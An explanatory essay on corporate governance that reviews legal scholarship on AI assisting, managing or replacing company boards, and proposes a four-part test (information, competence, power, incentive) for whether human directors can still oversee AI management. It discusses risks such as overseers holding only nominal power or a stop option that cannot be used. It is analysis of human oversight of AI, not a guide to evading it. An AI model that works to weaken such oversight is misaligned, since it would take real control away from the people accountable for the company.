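# Self-Driving Corporations and the Remaining Role of Human Directors

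## What does a board of directors do, and what would AI management change?

A self-driving corporation is a company in which AI, rather than a board of human directors, makes the top-level decisions. *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), by the Oxford law professors Armour and Eidenmüller, proposed the name. A less drastic possibility is AI management under a human board, in which AI systems make the decisions that executives make today and the directors keep only the jobs of setting objectives and auditing results. Corporate lawyers disagree about how likely either arrangement is and how much work would remain for the directors. Judging that requires knowing what directors do now, which in a large company is much less than running the business.

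### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders supply a company's capital and elect its directors, who form the board. The board appoints executives (company law usually says "officers"), led by a chief executive, to run the business. One person may fill all three roles in a family firm, but thousands of shareholders own a large listed company and have almost no direct say in how it operates.

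Lawyers and economists call this the separation of ownership and control. Marks (1999), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, gives the usual explanation, a collective action problem. An investor who owns a ten-thousandth of the shares and spends a month investigating the management does all the work but gets only a ten-thousandth of any gain, so selling the shares is easier. The separation also has advantages. Investors can spread their risk over many companies, as Fama and Jensen point out in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), and a company can choose managers for their skill even if they aren't rich enough to own it.

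The drawback is that managers handle other people's money. Adam Smith complained about this in 1776, in a passage that Jensen and Meckling quote at the start of *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They define agency costs as the sum of what the owners spend on monitoring the manager, what the manager spends on guarantees of good behaviour ("bonding"), and a residual loss, which is the value still lost because the manager's decisions differ from those that would be best for the owners.

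The American bank Wells Fargo, for example, admitted to opening some 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge, which produced false quarterly earnings and lifted the share price. The scandal had cost more than $4.5 billion by the time Enriques and Zetzsche described it in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), and three chief executives had left within three years. The people in charge looked successful for a while, but shareholders bore much of the eventual cost. They also paid to overhaul the compliance system, which in Jensen and Meckling's terms is more monitoring.

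### Directing without managing

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* is the most important of the American state company laws. Under Section 141(a), a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise.

In *Board Manages CA, Inc. … No Way!*, Hinsey recalls how the words "or under the direction of" came to be added to the law. In the early 1970s, a prominent outside director of a large Delaware company noticed that the law required him and his colleagues to manage it, and he demanded a separate staff for the board so that they could. His literal reading was correct, but it made no sense for a company of that size. In 1974 the American Bar Association committee responsible for the model statute rewrote it to allow management "under the direction of" the board, and Delaware made a comparable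 change. A board may involve itself in daily business as deeply as it likes, but it has no obligation to do so.

Few boards could run a large company themselves. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive search firm, counted an average of 10.7 directors on the boards of S&P 500 companies. Of these, 9.2 were independent, which roughly means that they had no job at the company and no other close tie to it. The boards met an average of 7.1 times a year, down from 8.1 a decade earlier. Directors of public companies surveyed by Spencer Stuart (2024) reported an average workload of 242 hours a year, or about six working weeks.

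Fama and Jensen split any decision into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it, and monitoring the results. They argue that where managers own little of the firm, organisations survive by giving initiation and implementation to one group and ratification and monitoring to another, so that nobody has exclusive control over a decision from start to finish. At the top of a listed company, the board does the ratifying and monitoring.

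Scholars describe the typical board as a monitoring board, an idea they trace to the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg's 1976 work. In Enriques and Zetzsche's account, directors compare the share price with their inside knowledge and try to work out whether a poor result reflects incompetence, bad luck or a plan the market has not yet understood. Then they decide whether the chief executive should stay. They also approve the company's strategy, but they act more as a sounding board than as its authors, because executives supply both the proposal and the information behind it. Board committees oversee risk management and legal compliance. Directors also handle matters on which executives have a conflict of interest, chiefly the executives' own pay and dealings with the company.

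The second function is mediation. Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout argued in 1999 that a corporation is a "mediating hierarchy", in which the board balances the partly conflicting interests of the people who contribute to the firm. Others, such as Stephen Bainbridge, think this describes few real companies. Enriques and Zetzsche emphasise the dialogue between directors and large institutional investors, and cite a McKinsey report according to which boards spent 9% of their meeting time on shareholders and other stakeholders in 2017, up from nothing in 2013. Mediation probably poses a different problem for AI than monitoring does, because shareholders and employees might still disagree about what a target should be even if a system could measure very well whether managers hit it.

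### The duties of directors

Directors owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders. Delaware's guide to its corporate law, *The Delaware Way*, describes the main ones. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and not use their position for personal benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, by reading the material information critically. They may rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Under the duty of care, courts step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person in that position would do. A company's charter may also free directors from paying any damages for carelessness.

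The charter cannot do the same for disloyalty, and Delaware treats the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports problems to them, and they must act on its warnings. Courts have addressed how much effort this requires in a long line of cases.

Under the business judgment rule, though, a court will not second-guess the directors' decision, however badly it turned out, if most of them had no conflict of interest and they took due care and acted in good faith.

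Finally, § 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires each director to be "a natural person", meaning a human, so neither a company nor software can hold a seat. Section 142, which covers officers, has no equivalent requirement, although it does refer to the "person" who holds an office. Some legal systems don't require human directors, and Armour and Eidenmüller base part of their argument on those systems.

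### Three degrees of AI involvement

AI can have a larger or smaller role in this structure. In the smallest role, it assists the directors by summarising board papers, checking the accounts for oddities or modelling an acquisition, and the humans decide. Enriques and Zetzsche expected AI to stay in this role for the foreseeable future, alongside the lawyers and accountants who already advise boards. In *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of senior executives by PwC and The Conference Board, 99% thought that boards should be using AI for oversight.

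At the next level, AI manages the company under a human board. The systems make decisions on matters such as prices, hiring and investment, with or without human executives. The directors set the objectives and audit what the systems do. A board limited to these tasks is a reduced board. At the deepest level, the company has no human directors. Current Delaware law does not allow this for corporations, and it would also leave no person to bear a duty of oversight.

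The middle arrangement looks closer than it did in 2020, when Armour and Eidenmüller were confident that the AI of the day would not replace humans in the executive suite. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have improved a lot since then. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time, up from about one hour in March 2025. These are largely software tasks. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work by giving agents real freelance projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its model Fable 5.2 produced work judged at least as good as a human professional's on 41.3% of these projects, compared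 with 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025.

That is already a fair part of the work managers delegate. It is weaker evidence about the managers' own job, because freelancers work from a client's brief, while a chief executive has to decide which markets to leave without one, and it may not be clear for years whether the decision was right. AI management of an entire large company is still a projection, but it is no longer hard to imagine.

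If AI managed a company, it would, in Fama and Jensen's terms, initiate and implement decisions while the board continued to ratify and monitor them. The board's formal role would hardly change, which may be why a reduced board sounds like a modest proposal. Most of the difference would be at the levels below the board. In a large company, the knowledge needed to check decisions is spread among many people, and Fama and Jensen expect the checking to be spread in the same way, with people at each level supervising the level below. Boards get some of their information from divisional managers and internal auditors. If AI does their work as well, the directors, with their 242 hours a year, may be the only humans left who check anything.

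AI management would also change how the board disciplines management. Directors discipline a chief executive through pay and the threat of dismissal. They could replace an AI system, but a bonus would not improve its behaviour, and the people who built or selected it have their own interests.

### When is a role more than a title?

A board can hold all its legal powers and still make no difference to what the company does. A role is substantive if the people in it can change the company's conduct and have reason to; otherwise it is formal or nominal. Company law offers no ready-made way of telling the two apart, so what follows relies on a working test with four parts:

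- Information: do the directors know what the company is doing, early enough to act?
- Competence: can they tell whether it is a good idea?
- Power: if they object, does the company's conduct change?
- Incentive: do they have enough reason to object when they should?

A board has to pass all four. Directors who understand everything and can stop nothing are spectators.

The test borrows from research on boards and research on human oversight of AI, which offer rather similar lists of requirements. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015), in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring*, argue that a director needs independence, expertise, "bandwidth" (time and attention) and motivation to monitor well. For AI, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective oversight requires causal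 power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists authority, expertise, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and adds coordination where several people share the job.

The lists differ most on power. Hambrick and colleagues leave it out, presumably because the law already gives directors power, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. Sterz and colleagues put it first, excluding people who can only observe and overseers who have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. This is a concern for a reduced board, whose directors might have every right to switch off the AI management but no way to keep the company running without it.

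Hambrick and colleagues also argue that the same director must have all of these qualities. A board might have an independent banker who cannot follow what the AI is doing, and an engineer who can but who owns a stake in the firm that supplies it. The board would then have both independence and expertise, but nobody on it would be well placed to monitor. Their article proposes this as a theory of what predicts governance failures and does not test it. The theory would help explain an awkward finding they cite, a 1998 meta-analysis in which board independence had no relationship with company performance.

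Many boards today would struggle with this test. In the survey by PwC and The Conference Board, only 41% of executives rated their own board as excellent or good, a record high. It would therefore be unfair to compare a reduced board with an ideal one. It should be judged on whether its directors would still have the information, competence, power and incentive to change what the company does, once AI supplies most of what they know and carries out most of what they decide.

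## What do predictions of self-driving corporations leave for human directors?

Armour and Eidenmüller's essay on self-driving corporations describes two stages. While AI only assists people, the board has more to oversee than it does today. Once AI makes the top-level decisions itself, the company has no human directors. In the essay, human directors oversee a self-driving company only if it is a subsidiary whose parent still has a human board.

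Other scholars who wrote at about the same time made different guesses about which humans would stay and what they would do.

### AI that assists people

Armour and Eidenmüller started from the AI of 2019. They cite an estimate that about 95% of machine-learning applications then used supervised learning. In supervised learning, people label a large set of past cases, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. The system finds which features best predict the label, and the company then uses the system on new cases. This method suits decisions that come up often and are similar each time.

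Such a system lets a company make the same number of decisions with fewer people, and it reduces some agency costs. A loan officer might favour a friend or avoid a difficult file, while the program applies the same rule every time. But a few people still have a lot of discretion, because they choose the program, select its data and decide how to test it. If they carelessly approve a credit model, the mistake can affect every loan the bank makes, rather than only those handled by one loan officer. Armour and Eidenmüller call the remaining agency costs "strategic" for this reason. They think total agency costs may change form without falling. Managers could even use AI to entrench themselves.

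Directors therefore have more work, because discretion has become concentrated near the top of the company, where they must oversee it. Delaware directors can't delegate their duty of oversight, so the two authors expect courts to look increasingly for signs that a board has engaged with these risks. Both authors would deny directors the protection of the business judgment rule where poor oversight of data and models harms people outside the company.

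### Data governance

Their name for this work is data governance, and they divide it into four parts.

One decision left to human directors is which data to use. A company that wants to train a model on its own records may have to rebuild the systems that store them. Data protection law, confidentiality and copyright limit what it can collect, and staff or customers may resent data collection even when it is legal.

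Another is the selection and training of models, which involves choices that directors, and not only engineers, ought to understand. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10,000 payments are fraudulent (the numbers are invented). System A flags 50 payments, and 45 of those are frauds. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 90%, and its recall, the share of all frauds that it catches, is 45%. System B flags 400 payments and catches 95 of the frauds, so its precision is 24% and its recall is 95%. Overall accuracy, the share of all payments classified correctly, is 99.4% for A and 96.9% for B. Because fraud is rare, even a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. A board that asked only about accuracy would pick A and miss more than half of the frauds.

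Armour and Eidenmüller point out that the choice between precision and recall depends on the use. High precision saves time for the people who check flagged cases, but high recall matters more if a missed case is expensive. No general rule determines the choice, so somebody has to decide which kind of error the company can tolerate.

A model's predictions may not fit the company's goals, because machine learning needs an outcome that someone can measure. Share prices, turnover and short-term risks are easy to measure. Managers may neglect harm to outsiders, ethical problems and long-term risks, which are harder to measure. The authors call this "dashboard myopia" and expect it to be worst in companies that pursue several goals at once. It can also occur without AI, as the false accounts at Wells Fargo showed.

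The last part is deployment, which requires a company to find tasks that suit AI, change its procedures around them, and train employees. It may also have to rethink pay and promotion so that employees want to use the systems. Decisions about deployment have become more sensitive since 2020. In *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, Ahern (2026) connects AI adoption with the displacement of employees' roles and asks how boards should treat employees' interests during adoption.

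Armour and Eidenmüller argue for a separate data governance committee of independent directors, recruited for their knowledge of technology. Most American listed companies have board committees for nominations, pay and auditing, but only 3% had a technology committee in 2013, and fewer than 7% had a compliance committee in 2017. New compliance problems tend to go to the audit committee, which already has many other duties.

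Independent directors have long struggled to keep enough distance from a company to be independent while knowing enough about it to be useful. But if machine learning works mainly on generic problems, an outsider who knows how such systems usually go wrong can ask good questions without knowing the business intimately.

This was a reasonable argument in 2020, but it depends on AI being limited to generic problems. A language model that reads a company's contracts, emails and board papers can work on a problem that no other company has, and a director would need to know the company to judge the answer. The committee would also mostly improve the board's competence, but its members would still rely on executives for information about systems the executives had chosen.

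### One-taxi companies

In the essay's second stage, algorithms replace the humans on the board. Armour and Eidenmüller thought this could happen well before AI matched people at everything, because some companies do very little. They expected "self-driving subsidiaries" to come first.

One of their examples is securitisation, in which a bank typically moves a pool of loans into a separate company that collects the payments and passes them on to investors. Another is the self-driving taxi. If the software that drives the car also takes orders and sends bills, it does everything the management of a one-taxi company would do. A fleet owner could put each car into its own company.

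The owner would gain productivity and see clearly what each car earns. If a taxi caused a terrible accident, the victim could normally claim only against the assets of one small company, which would protect the owner at the victim's expense. One proposed remedy is compulsory insurance.

The subsidiary has no human directors, but its parent company does. The parent's directors decide to make the subsidiary self-driving, and investors who dislike the result can still complain about that decision. A pedestrian injured by the subsidiary's taxi would find no human director at the subsidiary. Armour and Eidenmüller think the duty of oversight, which they had earlier expected to grow, would have no effect there.

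Human directors have moved up one level in this arrangement, and the parent's board looks rather like a reduced board: it decides what the subsidiary is for, funds it, and reviews the results. It would probably also do fairly well on the test of a substantive role. The task is narrow enough for an auditor to check whether the taxi ran and the bills were right, and if the directors are unhappy, they can close the subsidiary while the rest of the group carries on. These advantages shrink as the AI's share of the business grows, and a parent made up entirely of self-driving subsidiaries could not close them all.

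### Would competition remove the directors?

The step from subsidiaries to whole companies rests on an argument about competition. If algorithms come to manage better than humans, companies that keep human decision-makers will earn less. Competition will then eventually force every company to operate without them, if the law allows it. Armour and Eidenmüller contrast this with driving, where lawmakers might one day have to ban human drivers. In management, they expect humans to be replaced mainly through market pressure.

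The argument that competition will force companies to replace people with AI is fairly convincing for executives but much less so for directors. Executives are expensive and cannot work around the clock, so a rival whose AI sets prices overnight has an advantage. By Spencer Stuart's averages, the whole board of a large American company works about 2,600 hours a year, not much more than one full-time job, so a competitor would gain little by saving those hours. Competition would push directors out only if they made decisions notably worse or slower.

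Directors matter when they stop the AI, demand explanations or delay acquisitions. Unfortunately, a board that does this regularly costs the company money, at least in the short run, while one that approves everything costs almost nothing and satisfies the lawyers. Competition might therefore keep boards in place but discourage them from using their powers, and such reduced boards could be quite stable. This is a conjecture, but it follows from the same premises as the prediction that boards will vanish.

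The essay's conclusion also requires AI alone to outperform AI and humans working together, which is harder than outperforming humans. And a self-driving company might beat its rivals because people outside it bear part of the losses from its mistakes. The essay acknowledges this problem, but it also predicts that countries will compete for such companies by relaxing their rules, at least at first, so it doesn't rely on the law to restrain the market.

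### Founders set the goals

Much of company law is concerned with loyalty because human managers may serve themselves. Armour and Eidenmüller write that algorithms pursue their goals "precisely and thoroughly". If they are right, agency problems fade and the choice of goals becomes the central question of corporate governance.

They illustrate the difficulty with German law, under which the management board of a stock corporation must act in the best interests of the company. The phrase is vague, and human managers fill it in as they go along. An algorithm, as the authors imagine it, would need a function that spelled out how much the share price counts, over what period, which constraints apply, and what to do when goals conflict. They ask whether anyone would want a self-driving company to run a nuclear power plant mainly for a short-term rise in its share price. Lawmakers may well decide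 not to give algorithms the latitude that human directors enjoy. (Whether anyone can write such a function well enough is a further problem.)

A fully self-driving company has no directors, so its founders choose its goals. The state would define a "corridor" of permissible objectives, and the founders would declare on registration that the company's goals lie within it. If the company ever left the corridor, it would face liquidation and removal from the register. The registrar would have no discretion to admit only companies that seemed socially acceptable, because such discretion would create uncertainty and discourage risky but worthwhile investments.

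The essay does not explain who would revise the goals after the founders die or sell their shares, though a sensible goal in one decade may be a silly one in the next. Shareholders are the natural candidates, but in Delaware today a change to the charter normally begins with a board resolution, so a company without directors would need a different procedure.

The prediction has not changed much since. Eidenmüller and Wagner (2021) reprinted the essay with the same headings as a chapter of *Law by Algorithm*. In the preface, they also warn that the wider spread of algorithms in law could benefit only a few people.

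### A board that chooses algorithms

In *Technological progress and the future of the corporation*, Hamdani, Hashai and colleagues (2018) instead describe a company whose executives remain human, while AI takes over the job of monitoring them.

They start from a familiar complaint that managers capture their boards, which then stop monitoring and pay the managers generously. They argue that an algorithm has no personal ties to executives and can process far more information than human directors. They cite Erel and colleagues, who used machine learning to propose directors and found that the candidates it favoured went on to outperform a sample of serving directors.

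They then imagine a board that uses algorithms for all of its main monitoring decisions, including nominating directors, hiring and dismissing the chief executive, setting executive pay and approving major transactions. The board's only remaining monitoring role would be to choose the algorithms. Directors could spend the time they saved on strategy, and companies would want fewer accountants on the board and more people with business experience. Much of corporate law would become about ensuring that the algorithms were good. Regulators might approve them somewhat as they approve drugs, testing for rare disasters as well as average performance.

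As a first step, Hamdani and colleagues suggest that a board should have to report to shareholders whenever it rejects the candidate its own algorithm proposed. This rule would give directors a reason to agree with the algorithm. If they override it, they have to explain why in writing and take the blame if the appointment goes badly, but they have an excuse for a bad appointment that the algorithm recommended. The board could still reject the algorithm's candidate, but it would have less incentive to do so. The proposal also assumes that the board chooses its algorithm freely, and Enriques and Zetzsche ask whether whoever chooses it has a conflict of interest.

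There is also a tension in the division of labour. If the algorithm approves major transactions, it decides on acquisitions and closures, which are a large part of strategy. Directors would be free to advise on these decisions, but the algorithm would approve or reject them.

Executives may not want the advice either. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) models a chief executive who can turn to AI as well as the board. In this model, asking the board for help suggests that the chief executive isn't very good and makes dismissal more likely, as explained in *AI in the Boardroom* from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), a research network. Companies that want honest communication therefore need a board that is somewhat friendly to the chief executive. AI can solve some problems that the executive cannot, and can make the executive better at solving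 others. An executive who can get help in private has less reason to go to the board, so directors could lose part of their advisory role and hear less about the company's problems, even while humans still run the company.

### One system for board and management

*Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (Petrin, 2019) describes the most radical change to the board. As a thought experiment, it assumes that AI will be able to take over the management of companies and works out what would follow.

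Petrin's reasons for the assumption begin with a distinction between administrative work, such as scheduling and reporting, and judgment work, which needs creative, analytical, strategic or interpersonal skill. Petrin (2024), in *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance and Regulation*, cites an Accenture survey in which managers below board level spent 53% of their time on administrative coordination and control. For directors, Petrin estimates from McKinsey's data that judgment takes up about 72% of their time. The estimate is partly based on an assumption that at least half of the hours boards spend on performance, acquisitions, compliance and risk involve judgment.

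Hardly anyone doubts that AI can do administrative work. On whether it can also exercise judgment, Petrin divides commentators into "sceptics" and "believers" in a short summary called *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and leans towards the believers. Petrin argues that it is harder to believe that humans will always stay ahead in some area than to imagine machines that beat them at every task. This is persuasive about the long run but doesn't establish when it would happen. For the timing, Petrin relied on AI experts who thought that highly advanced machine intelligence might arrive in 20 to 30 years.

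If the assumption holds, the board shrinks as AI takes over more of its tasks, until a single system replaces the group. Petrin calls this a "fused board", with software that reproduces the benefits of having several independent people. The separation between board and management then disappears too. Boards exist chiefly to monitor managers who may serve themselves, and they meet only occasionally because directors are busy. Properly programmed software would be neither self-interested nor short of time, so one system could do both jobs.

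Petrin leaves a role for shareholders, who might "appoint" the system and switch to another if they wanted to take more or less risk. The system would need much more specific targets than human managers need, but it might be able to pursue several at once, and Petrin suggests that maximising shareholders' wealth could become obsolete as a company's only goal. Petrin pays less attention to who would write the targets. Oversight would come largely from software design standards, and perhaps from lawsuits against the developers.

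Fama and Jensen's separation of proposing decisions from ratifying them guards against self-interest, but boards also catch honest mistakes, and fusing the two roles would weaken that check. If one system both proposes an acquisition and approves it, an error in its assessment of the market will probably go unnoticed. A company could use two different systems, but that would restore the division between management and board that Petrin expects to disappear.

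*AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, predicts that AI will make boards far more effective by narrowing the gap between what directors and managers know, keeping directors' attention on the company between meetings and moderating group dynamics. This is nearly the opposite of Petrin's conclusion, but the two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because INSEAD's is about directors who use AI themselves, while Petrin expects companies to end up with no human directors.

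### Ultimate management stays with people

In *Robots in the Boardroom*, a 2018 book chapter, Möslein approaches the subject through existing law and distinguishes three types of AI by who holds the right to decide. Humans hold it with assisted AI, humans and machines share it with augmented AI, and machines hold all of it with autonomous AI. He thinks the important distinction for company law is between supporting directors and replacing them.

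Möslein found no statute or case on delegation to AI, so he reasons from the rules on delegation to people. Directors may delegate tasks, and even some decisions, but they must keep the core of management. Few legal systems define that core, but Swiss legislative materials describe it as developing the company's strategic goals, determining the means to reach them, and checking whether the company pursues them. A reduced board would still set the goals and check whether the company pursues them, but would leave most of the means to AI. Under the Swiss definition, that may be too much delegation, depending on how detailed the board's decisions about the means have to be.

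Directors must also supervise what they delegate. Möslein says they should choose carefully which system to use and for which tasks, and understand broadly how it works, but need not know every line of its code. As a model, he uses German rules on algorithmic trading, which require securities firms to keep their systems stable, set limits on trading and prevent erroneous orders. He also suggests that humans should double-check the AI's decisions. That is practical for a few large decisions a year, but a human board could not do it for a system that makes thousands a day.

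The law may eventually also require directors to use AI, because they have a duty to inform themselves. In 2018 AI was still too expensive and unreliable for directors to be negligent if they didn't use it, but Möslein thought that a duty to use it could develop as it became standard in boardrooms. A director might then have to consult AI and still be able to show that the final judgment was human.

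He was cautious about replacing human directors. He cited economists who argued that machines could predict but not weigh what matters to an organisation, so he expected robot directors to serve alongside human ones at first, perhaps in finance, where prediction matters most. He also thought that a robot was "unlikely" to breach its duty of loyalty. Armour and Eidenmüller found this too imprecise because, in their view, an algorithm acts in neither good nor bad faith.

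The revised *Robots in the boardroom* chapter (Möslein, 2025) keeps the principle that directors may delegate decisions to AI as long as they retain ultimate oversight. It adds a discussion of the EU's AI Act, which regulates companies' use of AI but has no specific provisions on AI in board decisions, leaving the matter to company law. If the law later allows AI directors, Möslein expects it to focus more on controlling algorithms in advance and less on judging directors' behaviour afterwards.

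### The limits of AI, then and now

All these authors had to guess what AI would be able to do. Armour and Eidenmüller complained that lawyers made strong assumptions about the technology without understanding its limits, and were careful about those limits themselves. They noted that experts put human-level general AI anywhere from ten years to two centuries away. No integrated system for managing a whole company existed. Most importantly, they thought AI could not directly help with most questions that reach the top of a company, because these come up rarely and differ from firm to firm, leaving too few past cases to train a model on.

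This last limit has mostly gone, because a general-purpose language model can analyse a company's next merger without a labelled archive of its earlier ones. Petrin's 2024 article reported early signs of the change. Two management consultants asked ChatGPT for disruptive business ideas for a European transport company, and its suggestions came close to those of a workshop of human executives. In another study, GPT-4 scored in the top 1% on a standard test of creative thinking. Having ideas is only a small part of running a company, and the consultants still thought experienced strategists were necessary. But these findings concerned the models of 2023, and by 2026 Ahern was writing about agentic AI as something boards were already adopting.

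The prediction that self-driving corporations would start as narrow subsidiaries also looks less reliable. General-purpose systems can work in every department of an ordinary company, so AI could gradually take over its management under an existing human board, without anyone deciding to found a self-driving corporation.

The shortage of past cases remains, but it now affects the people who check the AI. A bank can compare a fraud model's output with thousands of known frauds. But if an AI recommends leaving the Brazilian market, the directors have no such record to test the recommendation against, however good the reasoning sounds.

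### Who would set the goals and check the results?

| Prediction | What humans keep | Who sets the goals | Who checks the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour and Eidenmüller: AI assists people | Management, and a board with more to oversee | Executives and directors | The board, perhaps through a data governance committee |
| Armour and Eidenmüller: self-driving subsidiary | The parent company's board | The parent company | The parent's board |
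| Armour and Eidenmüller: fully self-driving company | Founding and owning it | The founders, within limits set by law | Insurers and courts, from outside |
| Hamdani and colleagues | Management, strategy and the choice of monitoring algorithms | Executives and directors | Algorithms that the board chooses and regulators may approve |
| Petrin | Ownership, and possibly the choice of system | Largely left open | Mainly those who set standards for the software, and courts |
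| Möslein: AI supports directors | Ultimate management and supervision | The directors | The directors |

None of these predictions exactly matches a human board that sets objectives for AI management and audits it. Möslein comes closest, but he keeps humans in charge because the law requires it and does not show that they would be good at the job. Armour and Eidenmüller say the most about what directors would need to understand, but they are discussing companies where human executives can still answer the board's questions. Hamdani and colleagues describe directors who choose the checking software but do little checking themselves.

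## What is the tech nirvana fallacy, and does the argument hold?

Several of these predictions depend on machines having no interests of their own. Petrin imagines software that is never self-interested, and Hamdani and colleagues imagine algorithms without "side interests" monitoring managers who have many. Enriques and Zetzsche object that this compares supposedly perfect machines with failure-prone humans, a mistake they call the tech nirvana fallacy. They expect that, for the foreseeable future, boards will keep their two main jobs of monitoring managers and mediating between the people with a stake in the company.

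### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

The name goes back to the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 accused a fellow economist, Kenneth Arrow, of taking a "nirvana approach" to policy (Econlib, *Harold Demsetz*). Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes the passage at length. People who take this approach compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one and conclude that the existing one is inefficient because it falls short. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other and choose whichever came closest to the ideal. He thought the nirvana approach also encouraged three other errors: believing that the grass is greener elsewhere, that lunch is free, and that people could be different from how they are.

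In a typical case, a textbook can show that a market produces too much pollution and that a tax would fix this. But politicians with their own interests write the actual tax, and officials enforce it, so the textbook tax isn't available. Similarly, a company can't buy the algorithm in a scholar's thought experiment. It can only buy a product that somebody built, somebody else sold, and a manager who earns a bonus probably chose.

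Demsetz's rule applies to boards as well. Anyone who defends them has to compare real boards, with all their faults, with real software.

### Shareholders with a perfect ledger

Enriques and Zetzsche call these products CorpTech. They include tools for setting executives' pay, finding directors, running shareholder votes and managing risk. Chiu and Lim (2021) later adopted the term in *Technology vs Ideology*. The term excludes software for ordinary operations such as sales, but the boundary is blurred. For example, a compliance system could have caught the false accounts at Wells Fargo only if it had access to data from the bank's sales operations.

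Their main target is *Corporate Governance and Blockchains* (Yermack 2015). A blockchain is a database that stores transactions in batches, called blocks. Each block contains a code computed from the block before it. If somebody alters an old entry, the codes for that block and all later blocks change, so anyone with a copy can see the tampering.

According to Yermack, if companies registered their shares this way, investors who could work out which accounts belonged to managers would see managers' trades as they happened. Managers could no longer backdate their stock options. Shareholder votes would also become more accurate. Yermack repeats a Delaware lawyer's estimate that nobody can verify who won a contest closer than 55% to 45%.

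The boldest idea is real-time accounting, in which a company could post all its ordinary transactions on a blockchain. Any investor could then draw up an income statement for any period without waiting for the managers or trusting the auditors. Yermack puts the potential savings in the United States at more than $50 billion a year, the total revenue of the accounting industry.

Enriques and Zetzsche combine this with similar work by other scholars into a prediction that shareholders will monitor managers directly and no longer need a board to do it. Yermack does not go that far. He says that changes like these could "dramatically affect the balance of power" between directors, managers and shareholders, but he acknowledges that publishing proprietary information has a downside, and he expects companies to recruit directors with different skills. The stronger prediction is partly Enriques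 and Zetzsche's own, but it follows naturally from Yermack's ideas, and their reply to it is the most durable part of their article.

They begin by noting that companies make money partly from plans their rivals don't know about. Investors would love to see sales figures for Apple's watch, but Apple has refused to publish them because they could help competitors. A company like that will not publish every transaction. A ledger also protects entries only against later changes and does not ensure that they are true. Employees at Wells Fargo could have entered millions of unauthorised accounts in a blockchain just as they did in the bank's own systems.

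Investors would also need a reason to study this information. Suppose two index funds each own 5% of a company, and one spends $100,000 working out how to vote on a merger. If its vote raises the company's value by $1 million, each fund gains $50,000, but the fund that paid for the research loses $50,000 overall. Index funds compete mainly on fees, so they have good reason not to do this research, and better company accounts don't change that unless the cost of deciding how to vote falls almost to zero.

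AI could bring the cost down that far. Enriques and Zetzsche considered this but thought custom voting software would be too expensive for most funds. They expected the two dominant proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, to build it and to reproduce the box-ticking that many people already accuse them of. This part of the argument is weaker now that a fund can skip custom software and have a general-purpose language model read the merger documents and set out the case on each side. Shareholders may well vote better as a result. But they would still vote only a few times a year and on public information, which is not enough to supervise a chief executive.

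Some investors do put effort into particular companies. Activist funds buy a stake and press for changes, and Enriques and Zetzsche describe their decision with a simple inequality. Activism pays if

R − (I + T + E) > 0,

where R is the return from a campaign, I the cost of information, T the cost of trading, and E the cost of engaging with the company and other shareholders. Full transparency would reduce R, because activists profit from knowing things that others don't. But technology also reduces I and T. If R falls from 10 to 8 while I and T together fall from 6 to 3, and E stays at 3, the profit from a campaign rises from 1 to 2. There could then be more activism, and more work for a board that mediates between the activists, the managers and everybody else. The two authors assumed that E would not fall much, because engagement is a social activity. If AI reduces it too, their conclusion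 becomes stronger.

Finally, shareholders need somebody other than the managers to talk to. An investor who wants the chief executive dismissed, or who thinks the chief executive's favourite project is a waste of money, is better off telling independent directors than the chief executive. These directors can also pass views between shareholders who would not trust management with those views. This argument is convincing whatever happens to technology, but it shows only that shareholders need an intermediary that management doesn't control, not that the intermediary must be a group of humans.

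### What AI could not do in 2020

A different proposal is to keep the board's functions but give them to software. Enriques and Zetzsche reject it, partly because there are things AI could not do, and partly because some features of corporate governance would remain even if AI could do everything.

Their doubts about the technology start with data. A system may learn from unsuitable past cases. Developers trained many compliance tools on about half a million messages from some 150 users, mostly senior managers, at Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, but few companies behave like Enron. Even a well-meant design could produce unintended results. Lambrecht and Tucker studied an advertising algorithm that was meant to be gender-neutral but showed advertisements for science and technology to more men than women, because advertising to women cost more. Small companies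 had too little data to train their own systems, and large ones hesitated to share theirs with outside developers who might become competitors.

Enriques and Zetzsche expected engineers to solve most of these problems, but thought AI would always be limited by its reliance on past data. They argue that this data does not contain the answer to whether a company should enter a new market or keep its chief executive, so these decisions require human judgment. But human judgment also comes from past experience. A director who thinks the chief executive should go is generalising from other executives, and probably from a small number of them.

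Ethics was another obstacle. The article calls training machines in it "an impossible challenge", because the norms are vague and even humans often can't explain their own value judgments. Ethical mistakes can be expensive, as when Facebook's share price fell 9% in a single day over a scandal involving a public relations firm, erasing $36 billion in market value.

Law poses a similar difficulty. When an employee breaks a rule, the right response depends on a combination of facts that may never have occurred before, and neither statutes nor contracts provide for every situation. The argument is that a "yes/no algorithm" cannot respond well to such cases.

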